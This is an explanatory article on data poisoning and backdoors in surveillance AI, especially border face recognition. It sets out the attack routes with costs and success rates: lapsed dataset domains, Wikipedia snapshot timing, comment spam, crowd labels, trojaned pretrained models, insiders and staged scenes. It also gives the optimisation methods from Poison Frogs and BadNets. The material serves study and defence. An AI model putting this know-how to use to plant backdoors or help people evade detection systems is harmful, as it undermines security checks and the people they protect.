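# Data poisoning of AI systems used in security and surveillance

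## What training data decides in a surveillance or security system

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of training data to make an AI model misbehave in the way an attacker wants. Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its rules. Face-matching cameras, network intrusion detectors and programs that sort intelligence reports all learn their rules this way, rather than having programmers write them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and several allied cyber agencies, explains that because a model's way of deciding comes from its data, anyone who can tamper with the data can change how the system decides.

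In its 2025 catalogue *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a spam filter discard legitimate messages by sending spam filled with words from ordinary mail and letting the filter learn from it.

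### A camera at a border crossing

At some border crossings, cameras compare the faces of arriving travellers with a watchlist, the set of enrolled faces that the authority is looking for, and send alerts to an officer. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* covers its use of such systems at British ports to find people who enter in breach of a deportation order or whom it wants for an immigration crime. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports that over three days at the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead, the software compared 2,038 faces from one camera with a watchlist of 1,942 and sent no alerts. Biometric Update's *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* reports that the United States trialled three walk-through systems at a Texas bridge in May 2026, though these are meant to confirm that a traveller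 has left.

Long before anyone reaches the port, a supplier collects photographs of many thousands of people, who need not have any connection to the border, and labels each photograph with the person's identity. The supplier uses these to train a neural network to turn any face into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. The agency runs its watchlist photographs through the trained network and stores the templates. At the crossing, as Immigration Enforcement describes its own system, cameras capture everyone who walks through a designated zone, and the software extracts a template from each face and compares it with the watchlist. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and when a score exceeds a set threshold, the software notifies the officer. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, the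 British police glossary for the technology, calls this notification an "alert". The officer then decides whether to stop the traveller.

The training data determine the network's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that turn a face into a template, but people choose the threshold. Immigration Enforcement uses 0.64, and Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* reports that the agency kept that figure after studying test results for the system that British police forces use.

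Poisoning the training data changes the face-recognition network, so it affects matching against every watchlist loaded later. Deleting a face from a watchlist hides only that person and leaves the network unchanged.

### How examples become a rule

Training is a search for the parameters that make the average error on the examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

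Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training photograph, $y_i$ is its label, and $n$ is the number of photographs. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer for $x_i$ with those parameters. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the answer gets further from the label. The expression $\arg\min$ selects the $\theta$ with the smallest average loss, which is called $\hat{\theta}$ and is what the supplier ships. In practice, a program only gets close to $\hat{\theta}$. It starts from arbitrary values, measures the loss on a few examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

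Nothing in the formula depends on where an example came from or on whether its label is true. If an attacker controls a share $p$ of the examples, the average splits in two:

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{honest}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{honest}}$ is the average loss on the honest examples, and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on the attacker's. The program minimises the total. Where the two parts conflict, a small $p$ gives the attacker little influence. But the attacker's examples may involve inputs that the honest examples never cover. A network with millions of parameters can then fit both, so a small $p$ limits the attacker much less.

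A toy example with one parameter, the threshold, shows how training data can change the rule. Suppose the program learns the threshold from eight pairs of photographs with invented scores. Four pairs show the same person and score 0.70, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.90. Four show different people and score 0.30, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58. Each wrong verdict adds 1 to the loss. Any threshold between 0.58 and 0.70 gets all eight right, and the program picks the midpoint, 0.64.

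An attacker then adds three more pairs, which score 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78 and carry the label "different people". The old threshold gets all three wrong, for an average loss of 3/11. A threshold of 0.79 gets them right and misclassifies only the original pairs at 0.70 and 0.74, for an average loss of 2/11, which is the new minimum. A wanted traveller who scores 0.75 would have triggered an alert under the old threshold but does not under the new one.

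The attacker never touched the software, and *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for a national-security readership, likewise notes that an adversary doesn't need to hack the system's code or network. The usual integrity check on software doesn't help either. A supplier's digital signature confirms that the finished model is the file that training produced, which is still true when the program worked correctly on bad examples.

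### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and drift

Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the model's parameters. Every camera that runs the model has the fault until someone repairs or replaces the model. Some attackers want the model to perform badly in general (an indiscriminate attack), while others want it to be wrong about one person or group (a targeted attack).

A backdoor, which some sources call a trojan, is a learned rule that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. Poisoning is one way to install it. In a face recognition system at the border, the trigger might be a pair of green-framed glasses, so that the network fails to match a wanted woman only when she wears them. The attacker has to manipulate both the training data and what the camera sees. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both.

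Evasion changes the input to a finished model and leaves the model itself alone. Sharif and colleagues, whose work NIST describes, printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass for someone else. Their frames exploit a weakness the network already had. The green frames could look much the same, but they work only because someone trained the network to respond to them. Evasion also ends when the disguise comes off, and it need not be sophisticated. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service.

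Data drift happens without an attacker. As the port installs new cameras, people wear scarves in winter, and the watchlist photographs age, the model's unchanged parameters fit the incoming faces a little worse each month until someone retrains it. Drift and poisoning can both show up as falling performance, so NSA offers operators a rule of thumb that gradual change more likely means drift and abrupt, dramatic change more likely means an attack. The rule is sensible against crude poisoning, but it does not help against a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance unchanged until the trigger appears. An attacker who knows the rule can also evade it by poisoning the data gradually.

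### Measuring an attack

Suppose the supplier's training set holds 100,000 photographs, and a tester has three versions of the network. The tester tests each version on 10,000 ordinary pairs of photographs, then on 200 pairs in which a watchlisted person wears the green glasses. The results are invented.

| Version | Poison count | Poison rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
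| Untouched | 0 | 0% | 99.0% | 1% |
| Backdoor for the glasses | 100 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 95% |
| Labels scrambled at random | 20,000 | 20% | 81.0% | 22% |

The poison count is the number of training examples that the attacker controls, and the poison rate is their share of the whole set. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which have no trigger. The backdoored version judged 9,890 of the 10,000 ordinary pairs correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Here the attacker wanted the model to report no match, and it did so in 190 of 200 cases. The first row matters because even an untouched network misses a few people in glasses, and those misses aren't evidence of a backdoor. The 22% in the last row isn't either, because that network has become inaccurate in general.

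A buyer who tests only on ordinary photographs would reject the scrambled version at once but could not tell the other two apart. *Mithridates* (2023), a paper on auditing training pipelines for backdoors, assumes that the attacker wants to preserve accuracy on the main task because nobody would deploy the model otherwise. The invented middle row is plausible. Hershkovitz reports that successful targeted and backdoor attacks frequently exceed a 90% success rate, and that effective attacks keep ordinary performance within about one percentage point of the original. He cautions that an attack with a 95% success rate in the laboratory can still fail in operation, for instance if the next model update removes the backdoor.

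### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false match is an alert about the wrong person. It interrupts the traveller's journey, may lead to an interrogation, and takes up an officer's time. Some travellers are falsely matched more often than others. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance warns that young children are harder for the software to recognise and to tell apart, so adding one young face to a watchlist may produce more false alerts about children.

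A missed detection happens when the system should raise an alert but doesn't. This helps the wanted person and hurts the agency and anyone the person goes on to harm. Without changing the network, the agency can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed detections.

Because wanted people are rare, even a good facial recognition system that nobody has poisoned can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Under British guidance, as reported by Biometric Update, the false alert rate should generally be 0.1% of comparisons or lower. A "comparison" here must mean checking one face against the whole watchlist, because counting each pair of faces separately would have allowed almost 4,000 false alerts for the 2,038 faces at Holyhead. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*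 (2026) adds up the Holyhead records for November 2025 and February 2026 and finds 10,264 faces seen and two positive alerts. A system with a false alert rate of exactly 0.1% would have raised about ten false alerts over the same faces, or five for each positive one.

False matches leave some evidence. An officer talks to the traveller and can discover the mistake, and Immigration Enforcement says it will look to keep anonymised demographic data from false alerts to investigate bias. A missed detection leaves almost no evidence. The British rules require the automatic and permanent deletion of images of people who cause no alert, which protects everybody else's privacy but also removes the pictures that could later have revealed the miss. The College of Policing defines its true recognition rate in terms of watchlisted people *known* to have passed the camera, so a tester has to know by some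 other means that they were there. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to aim for missed detections, because they produce no alert for an officer to review.

### What an attacker knows and controls

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research by Cinà and colleagues, describes attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the network's design and its settings, as a disloyal engineer at the supplier could. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most try inputs and watch what happens. At the border, that means walking past the camera to see whether anyone responds, which is slow and risky. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may know, for example, which kind of network the supplier uses but not its parameters.

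An attacker who doesn't know the details of the target model can still try to poison it. They can train a substitute model on similar data, design poisoned samples against it, and plant those samples in the target's training data in the hope that they work there too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* finds that most black-box poisoning attacks work this way.

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. NIST distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. It also considers whether the attacker can query the finished model and whether they control the labels. Attackers often do not control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform, but its label comes from anti-virus software or another outside method. An attacker without control of the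 labels has to use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still carries a label that looks correct to a person. A traveller who supplies a doctored photograph of himself under his own name would be doing the same thing.

A study's findings depend heavily on how much access it assumes the attacker has. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) compares three attackers: one who knows everything, including the test data; one who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure; and one who has only the training data. It sets aside the first as often infeasible, since companies keep their test data private, and reports that existing attacks of the third kind are weak and often fail against deep networks. These attacks aim to degrade a model's overall performance, which is harder than a targeted attack. *Mithridates* assumes an attacker who controls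 part of the data but not the training infrastructure, and notes that moderation on the platforms where data originate and collectors' quotas per source make it difficult to control a large share of the data.

NIST defends studying white-box attackers as a test against the worst case. This is the right way to test defences, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed in practice. A supplier's engineer and a stranger who posts photographs online may both poison training data, but a success rate measured for the engineer is weak evidence about the stranger.

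## How false data reaches the training set

An attacker who posts doctored photographs online cannot make anyone train on them. Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker already controls a share of the training set, and studies the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could gain that control, and describes two ways to get chosen content into datasets that people were still downloading.

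### Public and web-scraped datasets

Maintainers publish many of the largest image datasets as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name, because storing billions of photographs is expensive and republishing them raises privacy and copyright problems. Whoever wants to train a model downloads the photographs from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

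Three of the datasets they examined are collections of faces, mostly of celebrities. An attacker can change the face paired with a name in the index, though not the name itself. Someone who buys a lapsed fan site could replace an actor's portraits with photographs of a wanted man, and training would then push the network towards giving the two men similar templates. The table compares the face datasets with LAION-400M, a general collection of captioned pictures.

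| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |

An attacker with the public index could buy control of 0.01% of any dataset in the study for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

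To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, including at least three downloads of VGG Face a month. Their server returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nothing. The logs contain computers' addresses but not what people did with the data, so they can't show whether any of the visitors made surveillance software.

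To test the effect, the researchers swapped 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M, a poison rate of 0.00025%, and trained a model that matches images to text. Attempts to make the model mislabel one chosen picture succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to make a safety filter treat a picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Their other attack, frontrunning, needs control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but people who train models use official snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit stays in the snapshot after an editor has removed it from the live page. In 2022, a program copied the English articles twice a month in a fixed order and at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a given article:

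$$t_{\text{next}} \approx s_{\text{next}} + (t_{\text{last}} - s_{\text{last}})$$

If the program that takes snapshots of Wikipedia copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will copy that article about five hours into the next, so an attacker can predict when to edit it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying, and roughly 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. After allowing for edits that come too late, they calculate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. This matters to an agency that sorts reports in those languages, because multilingual datasets rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

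The researchers calculated these rates from the record of past edits and did not edit Wikipedia themselves. They expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below such rates. Hershkovitz repeats the estimate as 6–7% of Wikipedia's tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the study counted articles.

Some maintainers responded by adding hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes. By the study's 2024 revision, six datasets came with them, and the researchers had added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. Hashes protect only people who check them, and most of the download scripts in circulation ignored the ones that FaceScrub and PubFig had before the study began. Strict checking also rejects harmless files, because websites often resize and re-encode images. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that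 were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their originals.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until editors had reviewed it. The NSA's May 2025 guidance repeats both suggestions and still describes the snapshots as happening at known times, but its figures come from the 2023 study rather than a new check.

Newer work deals with the ordinary web pages that supply most of the text for language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's article would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies they replaced real comments with poisoned ages-old spam's modern cousin,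 short questions and answers that push a claim, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters for form, language and quality passed 5.5% of the pages that were left:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So an attempt on a random page has a 0.13% chance of success. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a language model. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skips them needs to post only about 6,300 comments.

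Both numbers are probably too low. Nobody posted anything on live sites, where logins and spam filters would stop many attempts. A page with one short comment from an attacker is also still mostly legitimate text, so it may have less effect than a document the attacker wrote in full. Advertisements didn't work at all, because their text doesn't appear in the stored pages.

Graf and colleagues also trained small language models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With one token in a thousand poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean instructions and conversations, the gap fell from 19 points to less than 3.

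Whoever builds a language model to sort or summarise reports has billions of pages and no original version to compare them with. The NSA advises organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check it properly.

### Bought and crowdsourced labels

A supplier that films its own street scenes still needs someone to label the people, cars and abandoned bags in them. If it hires crowd workers through an online platform, an attacker needs only a worker's account to submit false labels, without changing the images. The supplier then receives a file of labels with some errors, as it would from honest workers.

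Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which 25–35% of survey responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers that 3–5% of annotators acting together could systematically change a model. The research is weak evidence for this, because careless answers vary and a poisoner needs wrong answers that match.

Suppliers can also have several people label each picture and take the majority answer. Suppose that 5% of workers are malicious and the platform assigns three workers to each picture at random. The malicious workers win the vote on a picture with probability

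$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

An error rate of about 0.7% is far below 5%, but it still leaves about 700 wrong labels in a set of 100,000 photographs. If workers can choose their own tasks, the malicious ones can all choose the same pictures and outvote everyone else.

Wrong labels can easily make a model misjudge ordinary pictures. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes how they can also install a backdoor. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as four patches in the corners of an image, and works out which false labels to put on clean training images so that the model performs well until the patches appear. None of the training images contains the trigger, so a supplier who inspected them all would not find it.

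Buyers of ready-made data see even less of how it was collected or labelled. Hershkovitz warns that a compromised data broker, or a seller of synthetic data, could pass the same poisoned data to many customers. He bases this on how the market works and gives no actual case.

### Pretrained models, and why a closed system is not sealed

Training a large network from nothing is expensive, so developers often download a finished one and train it further on their own examples. Training then starts from the downloaded parameters $\theta_0$ instead of from arbitrary values:

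$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \Delta$$

The term $\Delta$ is the sum of the small changes that the developer's own examples cause. If none of those examples shows a person in green-framed glasses, a hidden rule about such glasses adds nothing to the loss, so nothing in the training pushes against it.

An intelligence agency can therefore keep its images secret, train on computers with no internet connection, and still end up with a backdoor that a stranger planted on a public website years earlier, because the backdoor was inside the model file the agency brought in. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models that AI development relies on. The programme concentrated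 on inspecting finished models because buyers can often see little or none of the original training data.

In guidance for owners of national security systems and others, the NSA tells buyers to ask model developers to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this for a poisoned model if nobody had found the poisoned data.

It is less certain whether the poison survives further training. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the preference for one company mostly disappeared, and it faded more in larger models. But they also cite work in which backdoors planted at the first stage of training outlasted later stages, and the 2017 paper *BadNets* had already reported a backdoor that survived retraining in an image classifier. A plausible reason for the difference is that further training changes how a model answers ordinary questions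 but leaves its response to a rare trigger intact, because the trigger never appears in the new training data.

An attacker can also skip the data and publish a bad model directly on a repository such as Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models. The attacker needs an account and perhaps a misleading name, such as Hershkovitz's example "GPT-J-unofficial", which imitates the name of the real model GPT-J. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the nullifAI incident, in which model files on Hugging Face could run hostile code on the user's computer. Safer file formats block that code but don't stop a model from behaving maliciously, and few developers sign their models. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports a test in which researchers got a tampered model file past Hugging Face's scanners and then removed it immediately. Neither case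 involved poisoned training data, but both show that a dangerous file can reach a repository where developers get their models.

### Insiders

An employee or contractor who can write to the training set can corrupt the data directly, by adding a few photographs, changing a few labels, or editing the script that crops and resizes every picture before training. The defender sees an authorised person making a routine change. This may be the easiest way to attack a closed system, which shuts out most strangers. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard procedures don't cover insiders, or outsiders who pose as trusted contributors to a dataset repository.

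Hershkovitz describes a hypothetical secure building whose face recognition system was trained on subtly altered photographs of one employee, who can then enter unnoticed. He also suggests that a state could place an agent in a foreign laboratory or a contractor's office to alter training data, and that an adversary could do the same by taking over an AI agent with standing access to internal data.

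A partner agency with insider access can poison a model it helps to train. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own examples and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. This keeps every partner's images private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the images behind a malicious change.

### Scenes staged for the sensors

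Some training data come directly from cameras and network monitors. An attacker can corrupt these data by altering the scene or traffic being recorded, without tampering with the recording system.

Smugglers could send empty vans with a white stripe on the roof past a border camera every week. Officers would search the vans, find nothing and record them as harmless. If the agency later trained a vehicle-screening model on those records, the model might learn that a white stripe means a harmless van, and the smugglers could then carry contraband in a striped van. The images would be authentic and the labels correct, so neither a hash check nor the provenance record, which shows where the data came from and who changed them, would reveal the attack.

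Researchers have demonstrated this with network data, using fake traffic to mislead a worm detector in 2006. For cameras, satellites and radar it is still theoretical, and Hershkovitz's examples, such as hostile ships painted with a symbol that a model has learned to call friendly, are hypothetical. The smugglers would also have to know that the agency keeps its footage and trains on it. The British requirement to delete the faces of people who cause no alert would keep most staged walks past a face recognition camera out of later training sets. Detectors that constantly retrain on what they observe are more exposed.

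### What different attackers can reach

| Route | Access needed | How far anyone has shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains in a public dataset | The index and about $60 a year | Researchers bought domains and trained poisoned models privately |
| Wikipedia snapshots | The ability to edit | Calculated from past edits |
| Comments on web pages | Software that posts automatically | Simulated on stored pages |
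| Crowdsourced labels | A worker's account | Attack designed by researchers; use on a real platform argued |
| Bought datasets | Control of a seller | Argued |
| Model repositories | An account | Tampered files uploaded to Hugging Face |
| Insiders | Permission to change data or scripts | Argued |
| Staged scenes | A place in front of the sensor | Demonstrated with network traffic; argued for cameras |

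The difference in money between these attackers matters less than one might expect, since a protester and a state can both afford $60. But the cheap public routes are hard to aim at a particular target. Someone who poisons a public dataset affects everyone who downloads it, and usually doesn't know whether the border agency's supplier is among them.

A state can pay to find out which pretrained model a supplier started from, recruit someone in the supplier's office, and wait years for the result. Insiders already know which model the supplier used, but there are few possible suspects, and the access logs may identify them. A foreign service or a criminal gang would also try to recruit insiders, so an outsider may be behind an insider attack.

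Criminals have much of the necessary skill. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already routinely buy lapsed domains to spread malicious software or steal data. But a gang is likely to want a quick return, and a model trained on poisoned images might take years to reach a camera, if it ever did. A malware detector that learns from files the public submits is a more natural target.

A few thousand protesters could add false data to a training set by posting comments, editing pages or walking past cameras, without breaking into anything. Some may want evidence more than sabotage. For example, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* mentions a proposal to poison pictures to prove that an image generator had infringed copyright. Protesters who want face recognition to fail for everybody would need an indiscriminate attack, which is harder than a targeted one.

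## How a few examples change what a model learns

An attacker who can add false examples to a training set can change what the model learns more with a few well-chosen examples than with many random ones. Researchers describe choosing these examples as an optimisation problem that contains another.

### The attacker's problem contains the supplier's

The supplier of a face recognition network searches for the parameters with the smallest loss on its training data. The attacker can't set those parameters but can choose some of the data, and so looks for examples that make the supplier's own search end in the wrong place:

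$$\max_{P}\ A\big(\hat{\theta}(P)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat{\theta}(P) = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D\,\cup\, P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

$D$ is the honest data, and $P$ is the set of poisoned examples, limited in number and appearance to what the attacker can insert undetected. Training on both produces the parameters $\hat{\theta}(P)$, and $A$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The supplier solves the problem on the right by training the model, unaware that an attacker is choosing $P$ to solve the problem on the left.

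What $A$ measures depends on the attacker's goal:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{degrade}} &= \text{average of } \ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\, y\big) \text{ over ordinary inputs} \\
A_{\text{target}} &= -\,\ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x^*),\, y^*\big) \\
A_{\text{backdoor}} &= -\,\text{average of } \ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x+\tau),\, y^*\big) \;-\; \text{average of } \ell\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\, y\big)
\end{aligned}$$

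An attacker who wants to degrade the network's overall performance wants the loss on ordinary inputs to be high. To cause an error on one chosen input $x^*$, such as one man's photograph, the attacker needs the loss to be low when the network gives a chosen wrong answer $y^*$. A backdoor must make the network give the wrong answer on any input that carries the trigger $\tau$ and right answers on everything else.

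In principle, the attacker has to retrain the model to find out whether a change to one poisoned example helped. That is feasible for a small classifier, but *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks. In most of the attacks below, the attacker therefore solves an easier problem and hopes that the solution also works for the exact one.

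### Degrading a whole classifier

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the images' labels but not the images themselves. Some wrong labels do much more harm than others. In the toy threshold example, the three false labels worked because those pairs scored 0.76 to 0.78. If they had scored 0.95 to 0.97, the best threshold would have stayed at 0.64, since moving it above them would have caused more errors than it prevented. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm by Xiao and Eckert that finds the label flips that maximise a classifier's error.

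In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) altered the example as well as its label. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest gap it can find. Its boundary shifts smoothly and predictably when one training example moves a little, which makes the two-level problem manageable.

The researchers trained such machines to tell two handwritten digits apart, for instance 7 and 1, from 100 images. They copied a random 7, labelled it "1" and added it to the training set. Then they calculated how the boundary would move if each of the copy's 784 pixels became slightly lighter or darker, and adjusted all the pixels slightly in the direction that most increased the loss on 500 other images. They retrained the machine and repeated the process until the loss stopped rising.

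In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, the model misread 2–5% of digits when the single image added to its training set was just a mislabelled 7. After the attacker altered that image, the error rose to 15–20%. The altered 7 was smudged and straighter, so it looked partly like a 1. The attacker knew the whole training set, which the researchers call generally unrealistic, and with so few images the results varied a lot from run to run.

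For language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage when part of the training text is corrupt. Its yardstick is perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. If $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\approx\; a\,\epsilon^{\,b}$$

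The constants $a$ and $b$ change with model size and training length, but the damage still depends on the poison's share of the data. If the same holds for images, a protester who wants face recognition to fail for everybody would have to add more poison whenever suppliers collect more photographs.

### Changing the verdict on one person

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that targets a single image and leaves every label correct. It replaces the two-level problem with a shortcut called feature collision. The last layer of a classifier works on features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image's pixels, much like the template of a face. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features.

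Suppose that the attacker wants the classifier to call one particular fish a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, $b$, and searches for a poisoned image $p$ near it:

$$p = \underset{x}{\arg\min}\ \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the photograph of the fish and $\varphi$ computes the features. The left-hand term pulls the features of the new image towards those of the fish, the right-hand term keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A person labelling the new image sees a dog and writes "dog". During training, the boundary between the classes has to move to put this image on the dog side, and the fish photograph ends up there too because its features are almost identical.

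Shafahi and colleagues tried this on InceptionV3, a network that others had already trained on a large collection of pictures. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with different targets, and the attack always worked. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points. They warn against expecting a 100% success rate in general, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images and so could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

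When the researchers let all the layers train, using a smaller network and tiny pictures, an attack with a single poisoned image failed. The early layers changed until they separated the poisoned frog from the target airplane, and the frog's features again resembled those of other frogs. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poisoned images, each from a different picture, and laid a copy of the target over each at up to 30% opacity. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It classified airplanes as frogs in 53% of trials when the researchers picked the airplanes at random, and in 70% when they picked the ones it had classified with the least confidence.

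A security agency's setup would resemble the first experiment if the agency downloaded a public network and trained only the last layer on a few hundred of its own photographs. The wanted man would not need green glasses or any other trigger, so the attack would still work at a gate where officers make travellers take off hats and glasses. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make Bob pass for Alice by adding Bob to group photographs that include Alice. However, they tested the attack on images of animals and vehicles, not faces, and their attacker knew the network's parameters.

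Later work relaxed both of the attack's main requirements. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made poisoned images that also worked against networks the attacker had never seen. Shafahi and colleagues had started even their second experiment from a trained network, but *MetaPoison* reports the first successful clean-label attacks on networks trained from random starting values. It approximately solves the two-level problem instead of using feature collision.

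### Planting a rule with a trigger

An attacker who controls the labels can install a backdoor by adding examples of the desired behaviour to the data used for ordinary training, without solving any optimisation problem. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this first with handwritten digits. They copied some training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark, and gave the copies a wrong label.

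BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another when the image contains a single bright pixel. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of a network trained on clean data, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel. Some filters in the networks' first layer responded only to the pixel. The paper reports that the attack works even when poisoned images make up only 10% of the training set, though that is a large share compared with later attacks.

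Researchers trained detectors on 8,612 pictures of American road signs. They used a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a sticky note, and relabelled stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The three resulting networks misread 90–94% of the marked stop signs, including a real one near the researchers' office. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data.

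The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives retraining for a new task. The researchers used the American network whose trigger causes a random wrong answer. In their scenario, a user downloads this network, keeps its early layers unchanged, and retrains the later ones on clean Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three.

| Network retrained for Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
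|---|---|---|
| From the honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the backdoored network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Without amplification, the trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13 points, compared with two to three points for the network without a backdoor on the same marked signs. The neurons that respond to the trigger were in the frozen layers, so retraining did not change them. But the user had replaced the layers that turn those neurons' signals into an answer, so the trigger still caused errors but no longer produced the specific one the attacker had chosen.

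People cite the paper for a 25-point drop, which is in the last row of the table. Gu and colleagues got this drop by finding the trigger neurons and multiplying their input weights by hand, which an attacker who can only supply data cannot do. They also controlled the whole training process, and in some of the digit attacks they had to change its settings before training would converge.

### A backdoor worked out by hand

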